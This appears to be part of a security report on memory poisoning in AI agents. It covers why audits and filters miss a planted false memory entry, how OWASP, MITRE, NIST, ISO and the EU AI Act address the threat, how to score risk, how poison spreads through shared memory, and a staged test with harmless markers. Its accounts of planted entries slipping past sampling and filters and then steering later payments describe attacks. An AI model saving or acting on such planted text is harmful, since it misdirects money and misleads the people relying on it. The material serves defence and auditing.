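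SI-10 is most useful where valid input has a known form. If the assistant keeps billing addresses in a separate field, software can compare each new one with the company's customer records and reject a mismatch. But a planted entry in free text doesn't violate any format.

When a company applies a check to the store and the planted entry still passes, the failure is one of method. Sampling is a good example. If an assistant's memory holds 5,000 entries and one of them is planted, an auditor who reads 25 at random has this chance of including it:

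25 / 5,000 = 0.5%

Auditors sample entries to check whether staff follow a procedure consistently. If all 25 entries in a sample were approved, that is reasonable evidence that staff do, but very weak evidence that none of the 5,000 entries is false. Reading all 5,000 would help only if the auditor could recognise a false entry.

By this standard, the gaps in asset lists, log retention and incident plans are mostly failures of scope, and the company can close them within its existing controls. Change control and input filters fail in both scope and method. Widening their scope would cover the files people can review and the places where text enters, but a plausible false fact could still get through. Single-session tests and access reviews fail mainly in method. A tester can list memory as a target but still reset it after every case, and a reviewer who knows about the memory store can still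 correctly approve the agent's permissions.

This division is based on how each check works, since no study appears to have audited a company with a known planted entry. A company could run such a test with little effort. Before the next internal audit, its security team could save a harmless false fact in an assistant's memory, such as a made-up preference for a file format, record where it is, and see which check finds it. If none does, the team can find out whether anyone applied each control to the memory store at all.

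## What do current standards and official guidance say about AI memory?

Audits depend on written requirements, so a company that wants its auditors to examine an assistant's memory needs a written requirement to cite. The documents that describe memory poisoning are voluntary, while the rules a company must obey and the standards it can be certified against mostly cover it in general terms.

An auditor can test a requirement only if it specifies which memory stores it covers and what counts as a failure. "Check new memories for malicious content" specifies neither. A company could instead require that no entry from an outside email stay in the accounts assistant's memory for more than 30 days unless an employee confirms it. The auditor can then list the entries by source and age, and any unconfirmed entry from an outside email that is more than 30 days old is a failure.

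### OWASP's entry on memory poisoning

OWASP's ASI06, the "Memory & Context Poisoning" entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, gives the most detailed advice. OWASP cannot enforce it, so the entry binds a company only if a contract or the company's own policy refers to it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists examples from the entry that go beyond a single planted memory: slow drift, in which many small false additions shift what an agent knows, and contamination that spreads between cooperating agents.

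In its launch post, OWASP (2025) presents memory poisoning as something early users of agents have already experienced, and cites an attack on Gemini's memory. This is probably Rehberger's attack, which had no known victim.

The entry recommends nine mitigations. Velida quotes them in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* and compares them with an agent he built to answer questions about his health data. The table paraphrases each mitigation and shows how far an auditor could check it.

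| OWASP's mitigation | What an auditor could check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt memory and limit access to it | Settings and account permissions | Very little |
| Scan new entries before saving them | Whether a scan runs on every write | How much the scan has to catch |
| Separate memory by user and subject | Whether one user's session can read another's entries | How to treat memory that a team shares on purpose |
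| Use only authenticated, curated sources, and keep sensitive data for less time | Source lists and deletion settings | Which sources qualify, and how long is too long |
| Record sources and detect suspicious updates | Whether every entry has a source | What makes an update suspicious |
| Keep the agent's own output from returning automatically to trusted memory | Whether answers or summaries go back into the store | Which memory counts as trusted |
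| Run adversarial tests, keep snapshots for rollback, and have people review high-risk actions | Test reports, a trial restore and approval records | How often to test, and what result is acceptable |
| Expire unverified entries | The age of the oldest unverified entry | What verification means, and when entries expire |
| Require two signs of trust before using high-impact entries | An attempt to retrieve an entry that has only one | Which entries are high-impact |

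The first mitigation is the easiest to audit, but it would not stop the false invoice address, because the assistant saved it through its own authorised tool. The mitigations that could stop it, such as expiry and the two signs of trust, depend on definitions that each company has to write. The sixth conflicts with a common product feature, in which assistants summarise their own conversations and load the summaries into later sessions. This feature puts an assistant's own output back into memory by design, so a strict auditor could fail every assistant that has it.

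Two pieces of sample code in Velida's article show how much the definitions matter. Both follow OWASP's last item. In the first, a stored message has a trust score that falls with age:

score after t days = starting score × e^(−0.01t)

The agent ignores any message that scores below 0.5, unless a person has verified it. A message that starts at 1.0 takes 69 days to fall that far. The false invoice address, used after 14 days, would still score 0.87 and get through. The second piece of code requires a score of at least 0.7 and either human verification or an age of less than 24 hours. The address would fail that check, but an attack that took effect on the same day would pass. An auditor working from OWASP's wording alone could accept either version.

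The list is still useful for finding gaps. Velida found that his agent kept conversations indefinitely, saved them without scanning them and had no adversarial tests. He suggests a 90-day expiry. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, OWASP also has a reference implementation of the entry, called Agent Memory Guard.

### OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications

On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published a separate list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, which is also voluntary. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and with memory it carries between sessions. Prompt injection is still ranked first, and OWASP has widened that entry to include injections that persist in memory. A company whose assistant keeps memories therefore needs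 both lists.

OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on incidents from public vulnerability databases. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard on the problem and fewer attacks succeed. Under-reporting could also explain it, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products rather than users' losses.

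The eighth entry, "Hidden Context Exposure", covers the risk that an attacker reads anything an application puts in the context window without showing the user. It replaces and broadens an earlier entry on leaked system prompts. The hidden text can include retrieved memories, but the entry does not cover memory poisoning, in which an attacker adds to that text.

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* suggests a test that an auditor could use almost as written. The tester checks that system prompts, developer instructions and tool definitions contain no passwords or other confidential data, and that security controls run outside the model. The accounts assistant could pass this test even with the false address in its memory, because a billing address is not a secret. Leaked instructions may still make poisoning easier, since they can reveal what an assistant tends to save.

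RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed, mainly to prevent exposure and unintended reuse. Purging would also remove an entry planted by an attacker, but encryption would not stop the entry from influencing the assistant as long as the assistant could still read its own memory.

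### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Security teams use its numbered entries to describe threats consistently. The entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers attempts to make lasting changes to an agent's behaviour through the text its model receives. Its sub-entry *Memory* (AML.T0080.000) describes changes that persist "to future chat sessions" and lists direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to plant them.

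The definition best fits a personal chat assistant because it describes memory as a user-specific database controlled through normal conversation. It fits shared channel memory, skill files and hooks less well, so a team that relies on this entry alone would miss several kinds of store. MITRE covers poisoned document collections in a separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which describes harmful content placed where an agent's tools will retrieve it.

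ATLAS sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot test a company against it, but can check whether the company's threat assessment considered these entries. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques. D3FEND includes both memory entries but does not yet link either to the parts of a system it affects. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database, rates the maturity of context poisoning as "demonstrated" and lists one mitigation.

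### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The main government document on agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance is not binding by itself.

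The agencies list memory as a component of an agent and as one of the components that give attackers more ways in. They warn that text from "memory bases" enters the context window and can carry prompt injections, and they include memory interactions in a list of activity to monitor. They do not mention memory poisoning or attacks that take effect in a later session. Their discussion of data poisoning covers only corrupted training data.

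Several of their recommendations would help against a planted entry if a company applied them to memory:

- Agents should show where the key parts of a response came from. For the invoices, this would identify the assistant's memory as the source of the address. It would not identify the supplier's email unless the store also recorded provenance.
- Companies should be able to return an agent to a version known to behave well. If the backup covers only the software and settings, the false address survives the restoration.
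- Companies should apply controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. The agencies' examples are user inputs, tool calls, data pre-processing and model inference, and do not include saving a memory.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives its customers more precise advice on the last point. It warns against checking only the content that enters through the public interface and ignoring tool outputs, messages between agents and memory consolidation. An auditor could turn this into one check for each write channel. Under the agencies' wording, a company could pass without examining any of these channels.

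Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would limit the damage from a planted entry more reliably than monitoring, but many companies already use agents for riskier tasks, such as sending invoices without human review.

The agencies acknowledge that standards are immature and direct companies to OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, which means listing how someone might attack a system. The guidance therefore includes OWASP's ASI06 indirectly. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) that using these frameworks before deployment could help a company later prove it had considered the risks. The firm also expects the guidance to influence what the US government requires of its suppliers.

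The wording of such demands matters. For example, one proposed US procurement clause would require contractors to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days from a security incident involving government data. That would not recover logs a company deleted before it knew of the incident. In the earlier invoice example, the company had already deleted its record of the write when the investigation began on day 104.

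### NIST's taxonomy, profile and overlays

NIST has one finished document on attacks against AI, one draft profile and a set of planned controls. The finished document is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), which NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists as final from 24 March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* defines terms for attacks and mitigations, including indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of document collections that a model retrieves from. A company can use these terms in a risk assessment, but the document is a reference work and sets no requirements to meet.

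The draft Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework consists of outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of certain types of data, and each organisation chooses how to achieve them. That inventory could include an assistant's memory, and an auditor could check it, but only if the organisation had chosen memory as one of the types to list.

The overlays could make the most difference. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and filling in details that the catalogue leaves to the organisation. For an agent, an overlay could state that the rule on unauthorised changes applies to saved memories, or that logs must be kept as long as the memory entries they describe. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, while most private companies that use it do so by choice or because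 a contract requires it.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST published the project's concept paper in August 2025. As of early December 2026, the only overlay text on the project page was an annotated outline, released on 8 January, for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, so it is not written for agents that save notes between sessions. The page gave no date for the agent overlays.

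NIST also renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, which may confuse anyone searching for it. It did so because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording, so if a supplier claims to follow the "COSIS agent controls", an auditor should ask which text the supplier means.

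### Standards a company can certify against

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a voluntary catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, a 320-question questionnaire and guidelines for auditors (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A company can submit its own answers to a public registry or seek certification from an outside auditor. This makes compliance with the matrix much easier to audit than compliance with the agencies' guidance.

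An audit may or may not cover memory, depending on how the company applies the objectives. Bregkou describes 13 model security controls and lists the threats they address as model poisoning, prompt injection, unauthorised access to models, theft of model weights and attacks on models in use. Memory is not on that list. A customer reviewing a supplier's answers should therefore ask which controls the supplier applied to each persistent store.

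The Alliance also compares its matrix with other standards. It finds that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and misses five. These figures reveal little about how well the standard covers memory, because they count every objective equally and the comparison can only find gaps in topics the matrix includes. If the matrix and the standard both omit planted memory entries, the comparison won't show the omission.

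ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard that organisations can be certified against. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation sets the scope and chooses the controls. The 2023 edition has 38 reference controls, including ones on data origins and event logs, but none is specifically about memory. An organisation could apply the control on data origins to everything its assistant saves, and an auditor could then check a sample of entries for a recorded source. But it could also receive the same certificate if it applied that control only to training data.

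Certification at least requires evidence over time, because auditors return to check that the management system still works. They check only within the scope the organisation has set.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only document here that places a direct legal duty on private companies, and its cybersecurity duty applies only to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter the systems' use, outputs or performance.

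Planting a false memory is such an attempt, so the general duty covers it. The article's list of specific attacks fits less well. It names manipulation of training data, manipulation of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A planted entry begins as an input but causes harm later, as stored data that the system treats as its own.

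Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that saves its own conclusions and reads them back has this kind of feedback loop. A developer could argue that the agent does not "learn" because its weights stay the same, and the article does not settle the point.

An auditor could not test compliance with Article 15 as written, because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. European technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply. The Act also requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would cover the 104-day invoice investigation if the logs recorded memory writes, but not a memory entry that caused harm a year after it was written.

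Most office assistants fall outside these duties because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, while one that sends invoices generally is not. Crowell & Moring describe high-autonomy agents as high-risk under the Act, but autonomy alone generally does not put a system in that category.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company planning an audit around Article 15 should check the current legal text for the date that applies to its system.

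### How the documents compare

In the table, "general" means that the wording could cover memory but leaves the company to make the connection.

| Document | Binding? | Names the threat | Sets a control | Gives a test | Requires evidence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP ASI06 | No | Yes | Recommends nine mitigations | Recommends testing, with no pass mark | No |
| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2026 | No | Yes, under prompt injection | General advice | No set procedure | No |
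| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Six-agency guidance | No | Only memory as a way in | General advice | General advice | Recommends monitoring |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | No | Partly, through poisoned document collections | No | No | No |
| NIST draft Cyber AI Profile | No | General | General outcomes | No | General |
| NIST agent overlays | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | Not yet issued |
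| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | No, but certifiable | General, through prompt injection | General | Auditing guidelines | Depends on the type of assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but certifiable | General | General | General, through audits | Yes, within the chosen scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | General | General duty | Left to technical standards | Yes, in general terms |

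## How can an organisation inventory and score the risk?

An organisation can list its persistent stores in a register, trace how outside text could pass through each store and lead to a harmful action, and estimate the loss each route would cause. The register provides most of the facts needed for the estimate and shows auditors the stores that ordinary asset inventories leave out.

### A register of persistent stores

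The register has one row per store rather than one per product, because a single product, such as Claude Code, can have several stores. To find them, staff can open a new session in each AI system and trace the source of all the text the model receives before the user types anything. They can then add anything the model can search or load later.

The rows below belong to an invented wholesaler with a support assistant, a coding agent and an accounts-payable agent, which pays suppliers' bills.

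| Store | What it holds | Who or what writes to it, and by which channel | Can outside content reach it? | Who reads it | Loads automatically? | Tools its readers can use | How long entries last | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant's shared memory | Refund rules, notes on customers | The model, under a standing write policy; support staff, by explicit instruction | Yes, through customers' tickets | Support assistant, 30 support staff, payables agent | Yes | Send replies, refund up to $100, and everything the payables agent can do | No limit | Head of support |
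| Coding agent's project notes | Build commands, coding rules | Developers; the agent, under a standing write policy; any installer a developer runs | Yes, through copied code and packages | Coding agent on 12 developers' machines | Yes | Edit and run code, submit changes to the shared repository | Until someone deletes them | Nobody |
| Payables agent's memory, run by a vendor | Suppliers' bank details and billing habits | The vendor's memory manager, under a standing write policy | Yes, through emailed bills | Payables agent, two clerks | No, the manager selects entries for each task | Schedule payments, send email | Unknown | Finance manager |

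Filling in the rows already shows that nobody owns the coding agent's notes, so nobody would notice a strange entry or be responsible for deleting it. The joint guidance from six cyber agencies recommends policies that define legal accountability and risk ownership, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A memory store's owner should have the authority to delete entries and to change what may write to it.

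The installer in the second row changes the file without going through the agent, so it fits none of the four write channels described earlier. Because MemoryTrap worked this way, the register needs to include ordinary software that can write to a store.

### Questions for vendors

The "unknown" in the third row is typical of a store that a vendor runs. The company cannot inspect the memory manager and has to ask how it works. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current agent systems for tracking where stored entries came from, so a buyer should not assume that one exists. These questions would fill in the row:

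- What stays after a session ends, including summaries, caches and backups?
- What starts a write, which model decides what to save, and does that model see the text of outside documents?
- Does each entry record the session and the source that led to it?
- Which other users, agents or products read the same store?
- How long do entries last, and do they survive if the user deletes the original conversation?
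- Can the customer search, export and delete entries, along with any summaries made from them?
- How much notice will the vendor give before it changes the memory design or the model that manages memory?

Until the vendor answers, the company should score the store on the least favourable plausible answer. If retention is unknown, for example, the company should assume that entries stay until someone removes them. The contract should include the vendor's answer about notice of changes, because a vendor can change a memory system without the customer seeing any difference. Mayer Brown also suggests that companies consider the agencies' recommendations when they manage these risks through contracts.

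### Tracing paths from source to action

A planted entry matters only if it can lead to something harmful. The agencies recommend analysing whole systems instead of individual components, and the register makes this possible because each row records both what can enter a store and what its readers can do. Starting from each source that an outsider can write to, the risk team follows the text to every store it could reach, then to every agent that reads the store, and then to the most damaging tool that agent can use. The wholesaler has four such paths:

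| Path | Source | Store | Agent | Consequential action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier's email | Payables memory | Payables agent | Pays the wrong account |
| B | Customer's ticket | Support memory | Payables agent | Pays a large false refund |
| C | Software package | Project notes | Coding agent | Adds insecure code to the shared repository |
| D | Customer's ticket | Support memory | Support assistant | Pays a false refund of up to $100 |

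Reviewing either product alone would not reveal Path B. The payables agent reads the support memory when a refund is too large for the support assistant to issue, so a member of the public could influence payments without writing to the finance department.

Before it has any figures, the team can roughly rank the paths by asking how much one action could cost, whether the company could reverse it, and how easily an outsider can reach the source. Path A comes first because anyone can send an email and a completed payment is hard to recover. Path B works only if a large refund claim is open at the right time. Path C depends on a developer installing a bad package, but one insecure change can reach every customer who uses the software. Path D comes last because of the $100 limit.

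The harm a hidden rule can do depends more on the system's tools than on the rule itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* compares the same rule in several kinds of system. In a chat model without tools, the rule can produce misleading text but cannot delete anything. In an isolated agent, it can destroy a disposable workspace. In a network of agents with shared memory and broad tools, it can cause damage across the whole network at once.

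The paper also uses cut sets, which are groups of controls that together break every path to a given harm. Filtering suppliers' email would break path A but not path B, while checking the payee against an independent record before each payment would break both. When several paths end in the same action, the company should therefore consider a control at that action before paying for one at each source.

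### A formula for expected loss

Paths that still look important after the rough ranking deserve an estimate in money:

expected loss per month = planted entries per month × matching tasks before removal × chance of retrieval and use × loss per action

A matching task is one that concerns the subject of the planted entry. The result is the company's total expected loss from the entries planted in an average month, including any loss that comes later.

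The example for path A is a false note that a freight company has changed its bank account. The exposure figures are invented. The payables agent reads 0.2 hostile documents a month, or one every five months, and pays 40 freight bills a month. Each misdirected payment costs the wholesaler $500 after any recovery. The other two figures are rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 with a separate memory manager: 46.5% for the write and about 76% for retrieval and use combined.

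The expected number of planted entries is 0.2 × 0.465 = 0.093 a month, or about one every 11 months. If someone removes an entry after one month, it causes about 30 bad payments:

40 × 0.76 = 30.4

If it stays for six months, it causes about 182:

6 × 40 × 0.76 = 182.4

The expected monthly loss is then 0.093 × 30.4 × $500, or about $1,400, if removal takes one month, and about $8,500 if it takes six. Dwell time therefore affects the loss as much as the number of attacks does. The sixfold difference doesn't depend on the published attack rates, provided the chance of retrieval and use stays constant.

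Actual losses would vary widely around the average. If hostile documents arrive independently, the wholesaler has about a one-in-three chance of a year with no planted entry. In another year, it could lose $15,200 from one entry that lasts a month, or $91,200 from one that lasts six. A finance director needs these per-entry figures as well as the monthly average.

Some combinations of inputs are implausible. A freight company would probably complain about missing payments well before six months had passed, so the longer dwell time better suits an attack that is harder to notice, such as a small extra fee on each bill. Pairing the largest loss per action with the longest dwell time would overstate the risk.

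### Why the result is a range

When Yang and colleagues tested a well-filled memory, the highest rate was only about 5% of later tasks. The table shows the payables calculation repeated with that figure.

| Chance of retrieval and use | Entry removed after | Bad payments per planted entry | Loss per planted entry | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1 month | 30 | $15,200 | $1,414 |
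| 76% | 6 months | 182 | $91,200 | $8,482 |
| 5% | 1 month | 2 | $1,000 | $93 |
| 5% | 6 months | 12 | $6,000 | $558 |

One planted entry could therefore cause between two and 182 bad payments. The two rates come from tests with different models, memory systems, attack texts and later tasks, and the published evidence doesn't establish which test is closer to the wholesaler's agent. The 76% rate applies only to tasks on the entry's subject. The 5% rate is an average over several kinds of work, most of it unrelated to the attack, so it is probably too low for an agent that only pays bills.

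In Yang and colleagues' tests within one kind of work, which started with an empty memory, the rates for GPT-5.6-Luna ranged from 7.76% to 46.26% of later tasks. At those rates, 40 freight bills a month would lead to between three and 19 bad payments. The rates include runs in which the system never saved the text, so they would be somewhat higher for an entry already in the store.

The search method alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. *MemPoison* tested two memory systems with 500 stored records, and poisoned entries corrupted between 38.61% and 44.42% of answers. One of the systems, Mem0, searched by both matching words and meaning. When it searched by meaning alone, its rate fell to about 21%, and the agent also answered more questions correctly without an attack.

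The six-month figures are also weak because the formula assumes that an old entry is as influential as a new one. In Yang and colleagues' mixed-task tests, influence fell on four of the five memory systems between the first ten tasks after the attack and those more than 30 tasks after it. On the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15%. Their longest series had 60 tasks, but the payables agent would handle 240 freight bills in six months, so it is unknown how far influence would fall over that period.

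Copies, however, could extend dwell time, because some memory systems write new entries that repeat or build on a planted one. When A-MEM was attacked with optimised text, about 63% of the retrievals that contained attack text included such a later copy. The company should therefore count dwell time until the last copy is gone.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* does not multiply its risk terms, because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. That is a good reason not to present $1,414 as a forecast. The formula is still useful for comparing paths and for finding which unknown matters most. Here the write rate adds little uncertainty, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 54%, but the chance of retrieval and use varies by a factor of 15. The wholesaler would therefore learn most by measuring that chance on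 its own agent.

### What CVSS, OWASP's system and FAIR leave out

Many companies already have a scoring method for security risks. Three common ones handle duration, sharing and reversibility differently:

| Method | Duration | Sharing | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | No measure | Partly, through impact on other systems | An optional label that does not change the score |
| OWASP's AIVSS 0.8 | Whether memory lasts across sessions, but not how long | Partly, through CVSS and a factor for links between agents | No separate factor |
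| FAIR | Only if the analyst builds it in | Only if the analyst builds it in | Through the cost of response and recovery |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software weakness from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Version 4.0 separates the impact on the vulnerable system from the impact on systems connected to it, which helps with an agent that can reach other software. But it has no metric for how long an entry lasts, whether a day or a year.

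CVSS version 4.0 has a recovery label with the values automatic, user and irrecoverable (Rapid7, 2023). It describes whether a system can resume its performance and availability after an attack. A payables agent that sends money to a thief keeps working, so the label would not reflect the loss. Labels of this kind also leave the score unchanged, according to INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*.

CVSS scores can understate the risk of memory poisoning. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored malicious skills for AI agents, and those that poisoned memory averaged 4.54. That was the highest average of any category it tested, but it is still in the lower part of the medium band (4.0 to 6.9). A company that fixes only high and critical findings would not fix a typical memory-poisoning skill. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) found that the older CVSS 3.1 gave similar scores to quite different attacks on language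 models, which made them hard to rank.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The formula is:

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools, persistence and links to other agents, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects whether attackers already use the weakness and is normally 0.97. M ranges from 1, for weak or absent safeguards, down to 0.67 for strong ones.

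In OWASP's own example, a disgruntled employee poisons the document collection behind a public-relations agent. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5:

5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 8.9

The attack's rating rises from medium to high, which is a clear improvement on CVSS alone. But persistence is only one of ten equally weighted factors and accounts for about 0.4 of the 8.9 points. An agent scores full marks for persistence if its memory lasts across sessions, whether entries stay for a week or forever.

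The persistence factor matters even less when the CVSS score is already high. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which applied an earlier version of AIVSS to a payment system for agents, gave a CVSS score of 8.3 to an attack that poisons an agent's context before it signs a payment. At that score, the AIVSS version 0.8 formula would add less than 0.2 points for persistence.

When a finding's AIVSS score is much higher than its CVSS score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent, for example by shortening memory retention. But cutting retention from a year to a month would leave the persistence factor at 1, so the score would fall only if the assessor counted the change as a stronger safeguard. In the payables calculation, by contrast, removing entries after one month instead of six cuts the expected loss by 83%. OWASP also warns against averaging the scores or giving much weight to decimals,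 because the difference in harm between 5 and 6 may not be the same as between 9 and 10. AIVSS is therefore better for sorting findings into bands than for deciding how much to spend.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates losses in money. It multiplies how often a loss event happens by how much each one costs, usually with ranges instead of single values. The payables formula fits this structure well, but the analyst has to define the event carefully. If the event is a planted entry, its cost must include every bad payment the entry causes. If the event is a single bad payment, the frequency must count every such payment. An analyst who combined the frequency of planted entries with the cost of one payment would get 0.093 × $500, or about $47 a month, and would miss the repeated payments that persistence causes.

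### Shared memory and correlated failure

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that one poisoned item in a shared memory store can affect every agent that queries it, while separate stores keep the problem local. Companies whose agents share memory therefore can't treat one bad agent as a contained problem, though companies often assume that failures in separate systems are independent.

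Suppose a company has 20 agents, and each has a 2% chance a month of saving a planted entry. These figures are invented. If every agent has its own memory, an average of 0.4 agents a month are affected, and two or more are affected in only 6% of months. If all 20 read and write one store, the chance that someone plants an entry in a given month rises to 33%:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

All 20 agents are then exposed together, an average of 6.6 exposures a month. Sharing the store increases the risk because attackers have more ways to write to it and more agents read each entry.

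Restricting who can write to the store lowers the average exposure, but all the agents can still be exposed at once. If all 20 agents read the store and only one can write to it, the average falls back to 0.4, but unlike with separate memories, all 20 are exposed together in one month out of 50. Staff would then have to check every agent's work at the same time, with no clean agent to take over. A second agent that reviews payments would also be a poor safeguard if it read the same false bank details.

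*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that corrupt information can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store. It proposes that a shared write should never silently widen the group an entry can reach. For example, a support worker's note about one customer should not become available to the payables agent just because that agent shares a memory with the support agent. In the register, the company can mark any store that more than one agent reads and add up the expected loss across those agents.

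Agents can also pass an entry back and forth. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example in which some agents are networked and others are more isolated but still read some of the networked agents' output. On average, each compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones before anyone removes it. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones.

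Within either group, each compromised agent produces fewer than one new case, so the attack seems bound to die out. But the groups keep reinfecting each other. For two groups like these, the cross-infection is enough to sustain the spread when the product of the two cross-group rates exceeds the product of the two within-group shortfalls from one:

0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.14

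Since 0.22 is larger, the attack grows by about 9% with each round of infection, even though a company that assessed the two groups separately would have judged both safe. In the paper's second calculation, isolation and faster removal lower all four rates, so each round is 38% as large as the one before.

### When to assess again

A score describes one combination of stores, tools and models, and any of these can change within weeks. OWASP recommends a new assessment after a material change to a system's agents, tools, models, memory stores or outside connections, after a significant change in the threat, and at scheduled reviews. Each kind of event affects a different part of the estimate:

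| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| An agent that reads the store gets a new tool or a higher spending limit | The paths and the loss per action |
| Another agent or team starts to read the store | The paths, the number of matching tasks and the correlated loss |
| A new outside source, such as a public mailbox, can reach the store | Hostile documents per month |
| The company or vendor changes how memory saves, searches or loads entries | The write rate and the chance of retrieval and use |
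| The company or vendor changes the model that answers users or the one that manages memory | The write rate and the chance of retrieval and use |
| Entries last longer, or staff review them less often | Matching tasks before removal |
| Researchers publish a new attack, or the company finds a planted entry | Hostile documents per month and the write rate |

A change in memory design calls for a new assessment even when the model stays the same. Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same models in set-ups that imitated different companies' assistants. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in the set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in those modelled on Claude and Gemini. Adding or changing a tool also calls for a new assessment. If the wholesaler raised the support assistant's refund limit from $100 to $5,000, the maximum loss per action on path D would be 50 times as high, and every entry already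 in the support memory would carry the higher risk. The new assessment should therefore include a check of existing entries before the higher limit takes effect.

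## How can a security team test for attacks that wait?

The wholesaler's loss estimate varied by a factor of 15 because nobody had measured how often its own payables agent retrieves and uses a planted entry. A security team can measure this without real attack text by planting a harmless detail in a document the agent will read, ending the session, and checking whether the detail affects the agent's work in a later session.

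### A test with a harmless marker

The team works in a staging copy, which runs the same models, memory software and settings as the live system but cannot pay anyone or send email outside the company. The team uses a marker instead of an attack. A marker is a made-up detail that the agent would never produce by itself. For the payables agent, a supplier's bill could state that payment notices to this supplier carry a certain reference code. If the code appears in a notice several sessions later, it came from the bill. A second marker can test actions, for example by stating that copies of the notices go to a mailbox the security team owns.

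One run goes as follows:

1. Save a copy of the store, then run the final task without a marker to confirm that the code does not appear by chance.
2. Place the marker where an outsider could place it, here in a bill emailed to a test mailbox.
3. Give the agent a normal task that involves the bill, and check in the log that it opened the bill.
4. End the session, wait for any background memory process to finish, and compare the store with the saved copy.
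5. Delete the bill and run several unrelated sessions on the same memory.
6. In a new session, ask for something that should bring the marker back, such as sending this supplier a payment notice. Record which entries the software retrieved and what the agent did.
7. Delete the marker from a copy of the store and repeat the final task.
8. Restore the saved store before the next run.

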